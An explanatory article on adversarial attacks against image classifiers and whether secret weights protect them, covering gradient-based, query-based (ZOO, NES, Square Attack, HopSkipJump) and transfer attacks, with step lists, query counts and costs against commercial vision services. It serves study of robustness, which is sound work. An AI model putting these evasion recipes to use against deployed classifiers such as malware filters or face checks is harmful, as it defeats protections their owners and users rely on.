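# Does keeping model weights secret protect a model from adversarial attack?

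## What does an attacker lose when the weights are secret?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which together with the architecture (the plan for combining weights and input) determine every answer the model gives. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others run closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting outsiders only send inputs and read the outputs. Developers keep weights secret largely for commercial reasons, but they also defend secrecy on security grounds, since an attacker who cannot inspect a model should have more trouble fooling it.

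These attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The change was invisible to people, but it made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, put the picture in a different class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists ways attackers could benefit, such as getting malicious files past a malware classifier or advertisements past an ad-blocker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these "evasion attacks", which target a finished model without interfering with its training.

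### Budgets, goals and measures

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an input, because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and "cat" would then be the correct answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). For images it is usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most four steps. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnails in ten classes. Both figures come from RobustBench, a public benchmark of classifiers hardened against attack.

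Budgets of this kind only loosely describe real attackers. A malware author, for example, can change as much of a file as they like, as long as the malware still works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the budgets because they make robustness measurable, and because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, any of 999 wrong classes counts as success for an untargeted attack but only one does for a targeted attack, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

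The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack achieves its aim. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For untargeted attacks on images the model originally classified correctly, the two add up to 100%. Both depend on the attack as well as the model. Nobody can compute a large network's accuracy under the worst possible attack, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on it, and a better attack can lower the measurement. The white-box/black-box gap is the success rate of attackers who have the weights minus that of attackers who don't, on the same model with the same perturbation budget.

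### From full weights to no answers at all

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. All other attacks are called black-box, but they vary widely in what the attacker knows. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what the attacker needs to know. With the white-box case added at the top, its categories give five levels of access.

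| Level of access | What the attacker gets | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, and so its gradients | Open-weight models; stolen weights |
| Full scores | The model's confidence in every class, for each query | A model with few classes, or one sealed in a secure chip on the attacker's own machine |
| Top-k scores | Confidence in the few likeliest classes | Most commercial image-recognition services |
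| Label only | The winning class and nothing more | A face-recognition check that answers "match" or "no match" |
| No queries | Nothing before the final attempt | A malware filter on a victim's computer |

An attacker on the three middle levels can mount a query-based attack, which uses the target's answers to improve an input step by step. The query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make, ranges from a handful to practically unlimited. Services charge for queries and cap their rate, and a cautious attacker limits queries to avoid attention, but nobody can restrict queries to a sealed chip that the attacker holds. An attacker on the bottom level can only mount a transfer attack. They craft the input on a surrogate, a model they hold in full and use as a stand-in, then send it to the target without knowing whether it will work. Hybrid attacks use both surrogates and queries.

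The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues has four dimensions. Two are query access and the detail of the answers, and the other two are the quality and quantity of the data an attacker starts with. Quality depends on whether the data overlaps completely, partially or not at all with the target's training data, in the images or in the labels. Quantity is either enough to train a useful model or not enough. An attacker who downloads a ready-made public model benefits from its training data without seeing any of it, so the survey treats such models as a further sub-axis.

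The 164 attacks cover this space unevenly. Many assume the attacker has a surrogate model trained on data from the same distribution as the target's. Hardly any assume the attacker has plenty of data that only resembles the target's, although the survey calls this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. For top-k scores, the most common format among commercial services, the survey found only one attack designed for them. Suya and colleagues built a better one, but it still did worse than an existing attack that uses only labels. Since a top score contains strictly more information than a label alone, the gap must be due to the attacks rather than the access. Published success rates at some levels of access may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do.

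### What stays public

An attacker without the weights still knows the task, because a service has to tell its customers what it does. They can often guess at the architecture too, since the field relies on a limited number of published designs. Researchers disagree about how much the attacker knows about the training data. Fenaux and colleagues say it typically comes from public sources, while Suya and colleagues say the data behind real services is often proprietary, with GPT-4 as their example. Each is probably right about a different kind of model, since academic classifiers share a few standard datasets and commercial ones frequently don't.

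For standard tasks, the attacker may not need the data at all. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, gathered 24 public pretrained models for each of three image datasets, half ordinary and half hardened against attack, with designs ranging from convolutional networks to vision transformers. Anyone can download such models and study them with full white-box access. Presumably, fewer public models resemble a bank's private fraud detector.

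### What a gradient is worth

The thing that disappears with the weights is the gradient. For a given input, the gradient is a list with one number per input value, and each number is the rate at which the model's error grows as that value rises. With the weights in hand, one backward pass through the network yields the whole list. The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, then moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error:

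δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here δ is the perturbation, x the input, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the error that training tries to reduce.

A linear classifier shows how much this is worth. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results; a positive total means "dog" and a negative one "cat". Suppose that all the weights have the same size, |w|, and differ only in sign. An attacker who wants a dog to pass for a cat lowers each value whose weight is positive and raises each value whose weight is negative. Every one of the 150,528 changes then pushes the score down by ε|w|, and together they move it by

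ε × d × |w|.

Each pixel changes too little to notice, but the effects are all in the same direction and add up. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist.

Now take away the weights, and with them the signs. An attacker who knows nothing can only choose the direction of each change at random. About half the changes help, about half hurt, and they nearly cancel. The sum of d independent terms, each equal to plus or minus ε|w|, has an average of zero and a variance of d × ε²|w|², so the score typically moves by

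ε × √d × |w|,

and half the time it moves the wrong way. The ratio between the two results is √d, or about 388.

With a budget of 4/255, the informed attacker moves the score by about 2,361|w|, while the blind one typically moves it by about 6|w|. If the picture starts out 200|w| on the "dog" side, the informed attacker can cross over by changing each value by roughly a third of one brightness step. A typical random pattern would have to change each value by 131 steps, more than half the full range, which would wreck the image. Trying many random patterns within the 4/255 budget doesn't help either, because the chance that any given one crosses those 200|w| is below one in 10²³⁴, by a standard bound on sums of random signs (Hoeffding's inequality).

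Even partial knowledge of the signs helps an attacker a lot. An attacker who gets a fraction p of the signs right moves the score by (2p − 1) × ε × d × |w|. A random pattern typically gets about 50.13% of the signs right, or the same share wrong. An attacker who gets 55% right has a tenth of the white-box effect, which is 39 times what a random pattern achieves. The factor of 388 therefore measures the gap between full knowledge and none, not the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, because real black-box attackers have the model's answers, related public models, or both, and any of these may reveal some of the signs.

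The example uses weights of equal size, which give the white-box attacker the largest possible advantage under the ℓ∞ budget. With unequal weights the ratio falls below √d, so 388 is the maximum for an image of this size. Under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall length of the change, the advantage doesn't depend on equal weights. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for any linear classifier the random noise needed to flip an answer is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor on the order of √d. They extended the result to deep networks, provided the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to the input, and reported a factor of about 400 for the ImageNet networks they tested.

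Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search freely, but only within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The smallest successful change grows by a factor of √(d/m), so confining the attacker to 1% of the dimensions makes that change only 10 times larger. On VGG-19, a standard ImageNet network, the measured factor at that level exceeded the prediction by 4% on average. Real networks therefore behave enough like the linear example for it to be informative, at least close to an ordinary image.

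Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, agree with the arithmetic. Their sign attack, which changed each pixel by at most a quarter of the pixel range, raised the error of a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. The noise barely helped because it rarely points in a harmful direction. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples instead of noise, reduced the error to 17.9%.

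### Kerckhoffs and his opponents

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher system not depend on secrecy and that it cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except a key, which the owner can replace. Relying on the secrecy of the system itself is called security by obscurity, a term security researchers use as an insult.

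Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and may keep secret only something small that is easy to replace and that queries cannot extract. They recommend white-box evaluation because a model that resists attackers who have the weights will also resist attackers who don't, but the reverse does not hold. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a system can make it harder to attack. They object to using obscurity as the main protection rather than as one measure among many, and to the habits it encourages, since owners who hide a system hear less about its flaws.

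Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model that last worry as a game. Hackers choose which systems to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad ones exploit them and generally profit more. Closed systems cost more to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward. With enough hackers, the first to find a flaw is more likely to be a bad one if the system is closed than if it is open. This result assumes that at least some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost, and that their reports lead to repairs. The second assumption is doubtful for adversarial examples. A developer can patch a software bug quickly, but Sitawarin and colleagues see no clear path to strong robustness in any model fit for deployment.

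Those who favour secrecy argue from the access attackers actually have. Fenaux and colleagues remark in passing, while explaining why they study transfer attacks, that white-box attacks "can be prevented by keeping the model secret" and that rate limits can deal with attacks that rely on queries. Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box attacker unrealistic and show how much accuracy is lost by preparing for one. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained model of the design they used classified 63.0% of unaltered images correctly, against 80.4% for an undefended model. Few companies would accept that loss to stop an attack that may never come. They would rather keep the weights secret, return only labels, watch for suspicious queries, and train the model against the attacks that still get through. Some defences work only if the weights stay secret. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial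 Attacks*, a 2019 paper on detecting query-based attacks, concedes that its method fails once the attacker learns the weights.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sitawarin and colleagues say that secrecy and monitoring have proved inadequate on their own, and Hall and colleagues don't ask anyone to publish everything. They disagree about which attacker a defender should plan for. Underlying that disagreement is the question of whether a model's weights are part of the machine or part of the key, which Kerckhoffs never had to face. Owners guard weights like a key, but replacing the leaked weights of a large model means training another one, while a cipher clerk could change a key overnight.

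## How can an attacker succeed using only the model's answers?

An attacker who can query a model can work out which way to push each pixel. Suppose the owner of the linear dog-and-cat classifier keeps its weights secret but returns the exact total for every picture. The attacker submits the original picture, then raises one pixel value by a known amount and submits the changed picture. The difference between the two totals, divided by the size of the change, is the weight on that value. Changing a different value in each further query reveals the other weights, one per query.

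At this rate the attacker learns 1% of the weights with 1,505 queries, plus one for the original picture. Changing only those 1,505 values by the full 4/255, each in the harmful direction, moves the total by about 24|w|, which is 1% of the white-box effect and about four times what a random pattern typically achieves. The picture that starts 200|w| on the "dog" side changes label after about 12,750 queries. After d + 1 queries (150,529), the attacker knows the whole classifier and can fool it on any other picture without another query.

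Deep networks are harder to attack this way, because their gradient differs from one picture to the next and changes as the attacker alters the picture. A full set of d measurements would be enough for only one step on one picture. But since 2017, researchers have found ways to fool undefended networks, first with thousands of queries per picture and later with dozens.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

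Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, carried the pixel-by-pixel method over to deep networks. The name is short for zeroth-order optimization, which means improving a function by looking only at its values. For each pixel value i, the attacker makes two queries, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, and estimates the slope between them:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

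Here x is the picture, eᵢ is a pattern that changes only value i, and h is a tiny step (0.0001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). The attacker computes the loss f from the returned scores. For an untargeted attack, f is the logarithm of the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the highest other score, and the attacker wants to push it below zero. The logarithms help because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its confidence in one class, which would otherwise hide changes in the other scores.

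Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, takes pictures with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps, so Chen and colleagues never compute one. They note that the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so a rough estimate is usually enough. ZOO estimates the slopes of 128 randomly chosen values, changes those values immediately, and then picks another 128. On ImageNet it also works with a noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values to search and which the attacker enlarges to fit the picture.

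ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet pictures, compared with 100% for the white-box attack it was modelled on. Its changes to the pictures were about three times as large in the ℓ2 norm. Each attempt used at most 192,000 slope estimates, or about 384,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller, ZOO's untargeted attacks always succeeded, with changes only 11% larger than the white-box attack's.

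A small search space may contain no adversarial example. Chen and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 classify a picture of a bagel as a grand piano, after the 32-by-32 search had failed on that picture. They succeeded after about 3.9 million queries by enlarging the noise pattern in stages to 128 by 128, while an attempt without the stages failed.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. They borrowed a method called natural evolution strategies (NES), which tries out random patterns and averages them, giving each pattern a weight equal to the score it produced:

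ĝ = (1/σn) · Σᵢ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

Each δᵢ is a pattern of Gaussian noise, n is the number of patterns, σ sets how strongly the attacker applies them, and F is the model's score for the class the attacker wants. The patterns come in opposite pairs, so the estimate depends on how much more each pattern raises the score than its opposite does. The attacker then moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate for that pixel, trims the result to stay within the perturbation budget, and repeats the process.

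The linear example shows why this can beat going pixel by pixel. Suppose the attacker spends the same 1,505 queries on random patterns. Each score depends on all 150,528 weights, so the attacker learns a little about every sign instead of everything about a few. For any one pixel value, the estimate is the true weight plus noise from all the others, and the noise is about √(d/n) times as large as the weight, or ten times as large here. Noise of that size still leaves about 54% of the signs right, which is worth 8% of the white-box effect rather than 1%. Flipping the picture takes about 1,700 random patterns instead of 12,750 single pixels. (The advantage comes from the ℓ∞ budget. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker could spend everything on the few pixels they know about, and the two methods would tie.)

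Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 patterns per step. In the linear example, 25 opposite pairs would get about 50.5% of the signs right, barely better than chance. But the errors differ from step to step and largely cancel, while the useful part adds up. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target classes and pixel changes limited to 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack succeeded against Inception-v3 99.2% of the time. It used a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single full gradient by finite differences.

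### Searching without a gradient

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with a random search, which makes random changes to the picture and keeps only those that help. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full budget. They then pick a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε. They keep the square if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The squares start out covering 5% of the picture and shrink on a fixed schedule. Throughout the search, nearly every pixel value is changed by the full budget, as it would be after a white-box sign attack.

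With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, this untargeted attack failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception-v3, where the median successful attack took 24 queries. It failed on none for ResNet-50, another standard network, where the median was 11. On a third network, VGG-16-BN, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures. These numbers are not directly comparable with those for NES, which had the harder, targeted task.

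Attackers need far fewer than d queries mainly because they don't need most of the gradient. The subspace result of Fawzi and colleagues implies that a small share of the dimensions is enough if the budget allows a somewhat larger change, and undefended networks can be fooled by changes well below the usual budgets. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack described below, gets the median ImageNet picture misclassified with a change of 0.007, a seventh of the budget used by NES and Square Attack. An untargeted attacker can also cross whichever class boundary is nearest.

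Pixels don't act independently, either. The first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a square fills more of these patches completely than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect by changing the same number of pixels in different arrangements. On ResNet-50, scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour took 73. The number of directions worth searching is evidently much smaller than d, which also explains how ZOO could succeed with 3,072 values.

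All these results come from undefended networks, and the budget of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that even advanced black-box attacks struggle against simple adversarially trained models. However, Square Attack rivalled the best white-box attacks on two adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits.

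### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the label has no numbers to subtract. In the linear example, the picture's total is 200|w| from the boundary and changing one pixel moves it by at most |w|, so every one-pixel query returns "dog". Small changes alter the label only right at the boundary between two classes, so a label-only attacker first has to find a picture there.

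Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented the first such attack that worked on large networks and natural photographs. Earlier ones, going back to 2004, handled only linear classifiers and a few close relatives. Their Boundary Attack starts from the far side, with a picture that the model already puts in a wrong class. For an untargeted attack random noise will do, and for a targeted one the attacker takes any picture of the target class. From there the attack walks towards the original along the boundary:

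1. Draw a random direction and take a small step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. Take a smaller step straight towards the original.
3. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the new picture, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts its step lengths as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the side where the model misclassifies the input. When far fewer do, the attack takes shorter steps.

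On ResNet-50, the changes the Boundary Attack found were only about 15% larger, at the median, than those of DeepFool, a white-box attack that also looks for the smallest possible change. But the Boundary Attack made 1.2 million queries per picture, averaged over 20 pictures, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times per picture. Much of the Boundary Attack's effort goes into reducing changes that are already too small for people to see. In one targeted example, a picture that the model classed as a Dalmatian already looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries.

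Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the name of the top result. They succeeded on several pictures but report no success rate. They found these models harder to fool than ImageNet networks, with much larger changes to most of the pictures and slight visible noise in some.

Attacks that use only the model's answers have an advantage over white-box attacks when a defence damages the gradient. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, pushes a network's confidence so close to 0 or 1 that the usual gradient almost vanishes. Gradient attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against it until researchers noticed that the gradient was still usable one layer further in. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels, worked without that fix, though the median change it made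 to an image was larger than on an undefended network, by 8% for MNIST and about 50% for CIFAR-10.

### Getting a gradient out of labels

The Boundary Attack throws away most of what it learns, because a step that lands on the wrong side of the boundary counts only as a failure. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put those failures to use. Each round of their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, has these steps:

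1. Blend the misclassified picture with the original and run a binary search on the mixture, until the picture sits just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Try small random changes around that point and estimate the direction of the gradient from the labels.
3. Step in that direction, deeper into the wrong class, halving the step if it overshoots. The next binary search then reaches the boundary at a point closer to the original.

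The estimate in the second step is

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ a small distance and B the number of directions, about 100 in the first round and more later. The function φ equals +1 if the label is still wrong after the change and −1 if it is right again. At the boundary, roughly half of the directions give each result. The formula adds up the directions that lead into the wrong class and subtracts those that lead out of it, and as δ shrinks, its expected direction approaches that of the true gradient. The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one result tends to outnumber the other. The full version subtracts the average of φ first, which makes the estimate less noisy.

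The formula closely resembles the one for NES, with a plus or minus sign in place of the score. For a linear classifier, an attacker who is at the boundary and sees only labels needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many random patterns as one who sees exact scores. The dog picture would take about 2,700 queries instead of 1,700, plus a dozen or two to find the boundary. Lacking scores is a bigger handicap against a deep network, where the boundary curves, so a gradient estimated far from the original picture poorly approximates the gradient near it. The attacker has to find the boundary and estimate the gradient again in every round.

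Chen and colleagues ran untargeted HopSkipJump against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The median ℓ∞ change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 (a little over 4/255) after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's median was still 0.030 after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to bring the change within 8/255 for about 70% of images, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. Targeted attacks on ImageNet were less successful. Their median change was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, and they did not match white-box attacks within the experiment's limit of 25,000.

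Later work has mostly tried to save queries. *ADBA* (2024) does this by dropping the exact binary search for where each direction crosses the boundary. It compares two directions by trying both at the same approximate distance from the original, and if only one fools the model there, that one is better. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are partly random. According to the survey by Suya and colleagues, gradient estimates are better for making a change as small as possible, while random search does better under a fixed budget. By 2023 random search gave the best results for ℓ∞ budgets, both with full scores and with labels alone.

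### What hiding the scores costs the attacker

An attacker needs more queries when the model's owner returns less information. Ilyas and colleagues measured the increase by running the same kind of targeted attack on Inception-v3 with all the scores, with only the top class and its score, and with only the top label. Like the Boundary Attack, the two restricted versions start from an image of the target class and move it toward the original image while keeping the target class as the model's top prediction.

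Attackers who see only a label also need a substitute for the missing score. They add slight random noise to the picture 50 times and count how often the model still returns the target class, since a picture deep inside a class keeps its label under more noise than one near the edge. Each measurement then takes 50 queries instead of one. The median number of queries per attack rose by a similar factor, from 49,624 with the top score to 2.7 million without it.

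The table compares these results with those of the other attacks. All the networks are undefended, and all the results are on ImageNet. For HopSkipJump, the budget is the median change, so by definition half of the pictures fall within it.

| Attack | Feedback | Network | Goal | Perturbation budget | Success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Inception-v3 | Any wrong class | No fixed limit; average ℓ2 change 1.20 | 88.9% | At most about 384,000 |
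| NES | All scores | Inception-v3 | Chosen class | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES, adapted | Top score | Inception-v3 | Chosen class | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |
| NES, adapted | Label | Inception-v3 | Chosen class | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 90% | Median 2.7 million |
| Square Attack | All scores | Inception-v3 | Any wrong class | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | Median 24, average 197 |
| Square Attack | All scores | ResNet-50 | Any wrong class | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100% | Median 11, average 73 |
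| Boundary Attack | Label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong class | No fixed limit; minimises ℓ2 change | Starts from a success | Average 1.2 million |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong class | ℓ∞, 0.057 | 50% | 1,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong class | ℓ∞, 0.017 | 50% | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | Chosen class | ℓ∞, 0.091 | 50% | 20,000 |

For the targeted attacks of 2018, hiding everything but the label multiplied the median number of queries by about 230 and lowered the success rate by nine percentage points, though the label-only attack was tested on 100 pictures rather than 1,000. The untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 allow a rougher comparison. Square Attack fools the model on half of the pictures within 11 queries, while HopSkipJump needs somewhat more than 1,000 with a similar limit on how much each picture can change, so attacking with labels alone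 takes around a hundred times as many queries as attacking with scores. This probably overstates the difference, since HopSkipJump keeps looking for smaller changes after it meets the limit. Both ratios depend on the attacks compared, and better label-only attacks would lower them.

Commercial services usually fall between these cases. Ilyas and colleagues tried their top-score method on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of labels with confidence scores. The list varied in length, and the scores were not probabilities. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with an image that looks like skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. This is a single example, and it used twice the budget of their other experiments, but they had no list of the service's classes and knew nothing about how Google had trained the model.

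If the owner neither caps queries nor notices the stream of near-identical pictures, whether a few thousand or a few million queries deter an attacker depends on their price. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models, after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median targeted attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker saw all the scores, $113 if they saw only the top score, and nearly $6,500 if they saw only labels. HopSkipJump got half of its pictures misclassified, at a budget of about 4/255, with 5,000 label-only queries, which would have cost $6.

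## Why do inputs made to fool one model also fool another?

Many adversarial examples made to fool one model also fool another because the two models' gradients usually agree slightly, and slight agreement can be enough. This happens even though separately trained networks have different weights and often different architectures, and a white-box attack uses the exact gradient of only one. An attacker can therefore craft an input on a surrogate and send the target few queries or none, which avoids submitting a long series of near-identical pictures.

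### Training a stand-in

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration against neural networks on remote servers. They did use queries, but only to train the surrogate (they call it a substitute), never to adjust a particular adversarial example. Their method needs nothing but labels:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
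2. Ask the target to label them, and train the substitute on its answers.
3. For each input, work out which way to move each pixel value to raise the substitute's score for that label, and make a new input by moving every value a fixed step in that direction.
4. Add the new inputs to the set, which doubles it, and return to step 2.

The third step finds inputs in directions where the substitute's answer changes quickly. The target's labels for these inputs help the substitute copy the target's class boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

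Researchers tried the attack on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that automatically train a classifier on a customer's data. They uploaded MNIST digits, trained substitute models on the labels the resulting classifiers returned, and used the substitutes to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the altered digits wrong, and still got 78.72% wrong when the substitute's training started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Substitutes trained with only 800 queries produced digits that fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. A trained substitute can be used to alter any number of images, so 800 queries were enough to produce 10,000 adversarial digits.

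These were easy targets, though. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 77 brightness steps, which leaves a digit readable but would ruin most photographs. And Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression, which is close to the linear classifier in the dog-and-cat example.

Doubling the set in every round soon takes a large number of queries. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), proposes generating new inputs from only a random sample of the existing ones after the first few rounds. Six rounds then took 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, with a success rate of up to 97.72% against Google's model.

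A substitute can be useful for an attack even if it classifies poorly. The one that started from trackpad digits recognised only 67% of MNIST test digits. In a separate test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71% accuracy. The substitute's architecture matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. In one comparison of nine designs, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76%, and the highest rate came from a substitute with the same design as the target.

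### How much of the damage carries over

Attackers can often skip the queries altogether by downloading a public model or training one on similar data. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of a white-box attack's effect they keep. Write ℓ for the target's loss and ℓ̂ for the surrogate's. A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about

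Δℓ ≈ δ · ∇ℓ

which means multiplying the change to each input value by the target's gradient for that value and adding up the results. The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ, so they choose the change that most raises the surrogate's loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, that is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Putting this into the first formula gives

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights has θ = 0 and raises the loss by ε‖∇ℓ‖, so a transfer attack keeps a share cos θ of the white-box effect. The other factor, the size of the target's gradient, limits what any attacker can do and doesn't depend on the surrogate.

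Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by ε according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and the share they keep is

Σᵢ sign(∂ᵢℓ̂) · ∂ᵢℓ / Σᵢ |∂ᵢℓ|

In the dog-and-cat example all the weights have the same size, so an attack computed on a surrogate that matches 60% of the target's signs has 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box effect. At a budget of 4/255, it moves the score by about 472|w| instead of 2,361|w|. That is 78 times what a random pattern typically achieves, even though the two models' gradients are nearly at right angles.

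The picture that starts 200|w| on the "dog" side therefore crosses over easily. The attacker has to change each value by 1.7 brightness steps, while someone with the weights would need only a third of a step. If the attacker used the full four steps, a surrogate that got only 54.3% of the signs right would be enough.

A transfer attack works here because the budget is nearly 12 times what a white-box attack needs, so the attack can lose four-fifths of its effect and still succeed. The same surrogate would fail against a target that a white-box attacker could only just fool within the budget.

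Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits and didn't query the targets. Transfer attacks came closer to matching white-box attacks when the surrogate's gradient aligned better with the target's, and the correlation was statistically significant. Attacks from surrogates trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well. A second test, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. But these models are small, and the derivation assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input is altered, so alignment at the original picture predicts transfer less accurately. An attacker also can't measure the alignment, because that requires the target's gradient.

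### Raising the transfer rate

Most methods for making adversarial examples transfer better are forms of averaging, and the linear example shows why averaging helps. Suppose an attacker has three surrogates with independent errors, each matching 60% of the target's signs. Taking the majority sign for each pixel value raises agreement with the target to about 65%, and the attack then achieves 30% of the white-box effect instead of 20%. Eleven such surrogates would give 75% agreement and half of the white-box effect. Real surrogates share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller, and adding a near-copy of an existing surrogate helps little.

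An attack on an ensemble of surrogates does this by adding up the losses of several models and following the gradient of the sum. Momentum averages over time instead. The attacker takes many small steps and keeps a running total of the gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖₁

The attacker then moves each pixel value according to the sign of g, the running total of gradients. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Directions that recur build up in the total, while those that reverse from one step to the next cancel out.

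With input transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the picture, so the final change doesn't depend on the exact position of a few pixels. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, lists many variants, including some that change the picture's artistic style or mix its frequencies.

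*LGV* (2022), short for "large geometric vicinity", builds an ensemble from a single surrogate. The attacker trains the surrogate further with a high, constant learning rate, so its weights keep changing instead of settling, and saves copies during this training. The attacker then crafts the adversarial example against all the copies. The high learning rate makes the copies less accurate on ordinary pictures but better as surrogates.

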